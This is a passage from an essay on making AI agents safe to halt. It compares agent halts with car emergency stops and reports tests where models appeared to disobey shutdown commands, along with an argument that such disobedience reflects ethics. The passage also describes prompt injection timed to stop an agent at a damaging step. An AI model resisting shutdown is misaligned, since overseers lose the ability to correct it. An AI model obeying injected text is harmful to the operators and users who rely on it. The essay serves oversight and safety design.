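People most need to be able to halt an agent when its judgement is faulty. An agent that has misunderstood its task, or is following an attacker's instructions, may also predict that stopping would do harm. If that prediction can delay the halt, the halt no longer protects people from the agent's error.

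In *Moral Responsibility or Obedience*, Boland (2025) argues that obedience is becoming an inadequate substitute for ethical behaviour, and that tests in which models appeared to disobey shutdown commands show early signs of ethical reasoning rather than misalignment. He is right that obedience and good conduct differ, and a halt in step 2 is a small example. But disobedience alone doesn't show why a model disobeyed. The model might have weighed the consequences, or its training might simply have rewarded finishing tasks, and an operator who has to decide within seconds can't tell which.

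The harm from halting is a reason to redesign the task so that an agent can obey a halt with little damage. In the example, the database could lift the block without the agent's help, and a single setting could replace the risky switch. If such changes reduce the share of time when halting an agent is dangerous from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the same halt damages ten jobs instead of 200.

The company can also provide two kinds of halt, like the Comfort Stop and the Emergency Stop in Fu and colleagues' car. An orderly halt would give a simple program 30 seconds to undo or finish the current step, while an immediate halt would cut off everything. The operator would choose between them. An immediate halt would sometimes do damage, but an operator who suspects an attack may have to accept that.

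### Where the comparison breaks down

A car at zero speed has stopped, whatever its software is doing, but an agent has no comparable physical state. After its model is shut down, a deletion it started may still be running, or a second agent may be continuing with work it was given. A complete halt therefore also requires withdrawing the agent's credentials and cancelling its outstanding commands, though cancelling a command can leave a step half done.

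The effects may also be beyond any one party's control. In step 4, the payment company has its own records and its own rules for correcting them. Nobody can freeze both companies' systems at the same instant to check whether their records agree, and a compensating transaction can't undo the fact that someone has read an email.

Few agents have agreed limits like those of a car's operational design domain. Anthropic's auto mode has rough limits: by default it trusts only the project the user is working on, and it has more than twenty rules about what to block. But "changes to shared systems" is a much vaguer limit than "up to 60 km/h". Companies also lack a common measure of exposure like the flight hour, so it is hard to say how often an agent's fallback should be allowed to fail.

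Some of the differences favour agents. Engineers can rehearse the whole migration on copies of the two databases, but they can't return a real car to an earlier moment and rerun the drive. They can halt the migration after every batch and at every point in the switch, and check the state it leaves. Fu and colleagues could search only a model of their car, while software engineers can run much of this test on the real programs. They should test a fixed migration program that the agent calls, because a model that writes new commands each time may fail at a point the rehearsal didn't cover.

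Agents also face attackers who want their fallbacks to go wrong. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, which is called *prompt injection*, and Willison worries about this more than about accidents. Anthropic scans incoming material for such instructions and adds a warning when it finds them. An attacker might not need the agent to do anything forbidden, because text that provoked three refused actions in a row during step 2 could stop the agent there and close the shop. An agent's safe state therefore has to remain safe even when an attacker chooses when the agent stops.
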